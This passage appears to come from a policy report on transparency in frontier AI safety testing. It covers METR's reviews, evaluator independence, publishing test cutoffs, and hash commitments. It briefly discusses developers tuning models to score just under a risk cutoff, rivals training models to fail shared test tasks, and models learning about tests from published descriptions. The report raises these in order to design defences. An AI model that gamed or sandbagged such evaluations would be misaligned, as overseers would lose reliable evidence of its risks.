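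METR used that right. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it reported that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that nothing important was missing except where noted. Such statements don't replace the evidence, but they show readers how much they are taking on trust.

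None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had promised in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU Code partly protects the findings of outsiders who test a model after release. If they follow certain rules, the company normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

### What to publish and what to hold back

There are good reasons for secrecy in biology. A detailed account of which steps a model helps with could show an attacker where to use it, and published tasks soon end up in training data. Barnett and Thiergart would also let developers withhold assumptions that might alert attackers to new threats.

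These arguments apply mainly to the tasks and the detailed threat model. Knowing that a cutoff is 29 out of 100 doesn't help an attacker make a weapon. Almost everything in the sample record could therefore be public, as long as the description of the test stays general. A regulator and at least one outside reviewer should see the rest. This arrangement is workable, since METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report on sabotage when it reviewed that report.

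A company already knows its own cutoff, so keeping it from the public would not remove the temptation to adjust training until a model scores 28. This answers another objection to publishing the cutoff, which is that it gives developers a target. Outsiders need the cutoff to check for suspicious scores just below it.

The objection is stronger when several companies share a test. A rival that knows both the cutoff and the tasks can train a model to refuse or fail exactly those tasks. Models might also learn about the test from published descriptions, as they did in the experiment with documents about safety testing. Keeping the tasks secret reduces both problems, and an outside organisation that runs the test can withhold the cutoff until it has tested the model.

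A developer can delay publishing the record and still prove when it chose the cutoff. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. When it later releases the record, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the same. The record should include a long random string, since otherwise someone could work out the cutoff by trying all the likely values. The developer should also register only one record per test with an outside body, so that it can't prepare several with different cutoffs and reveal the most convenient one.
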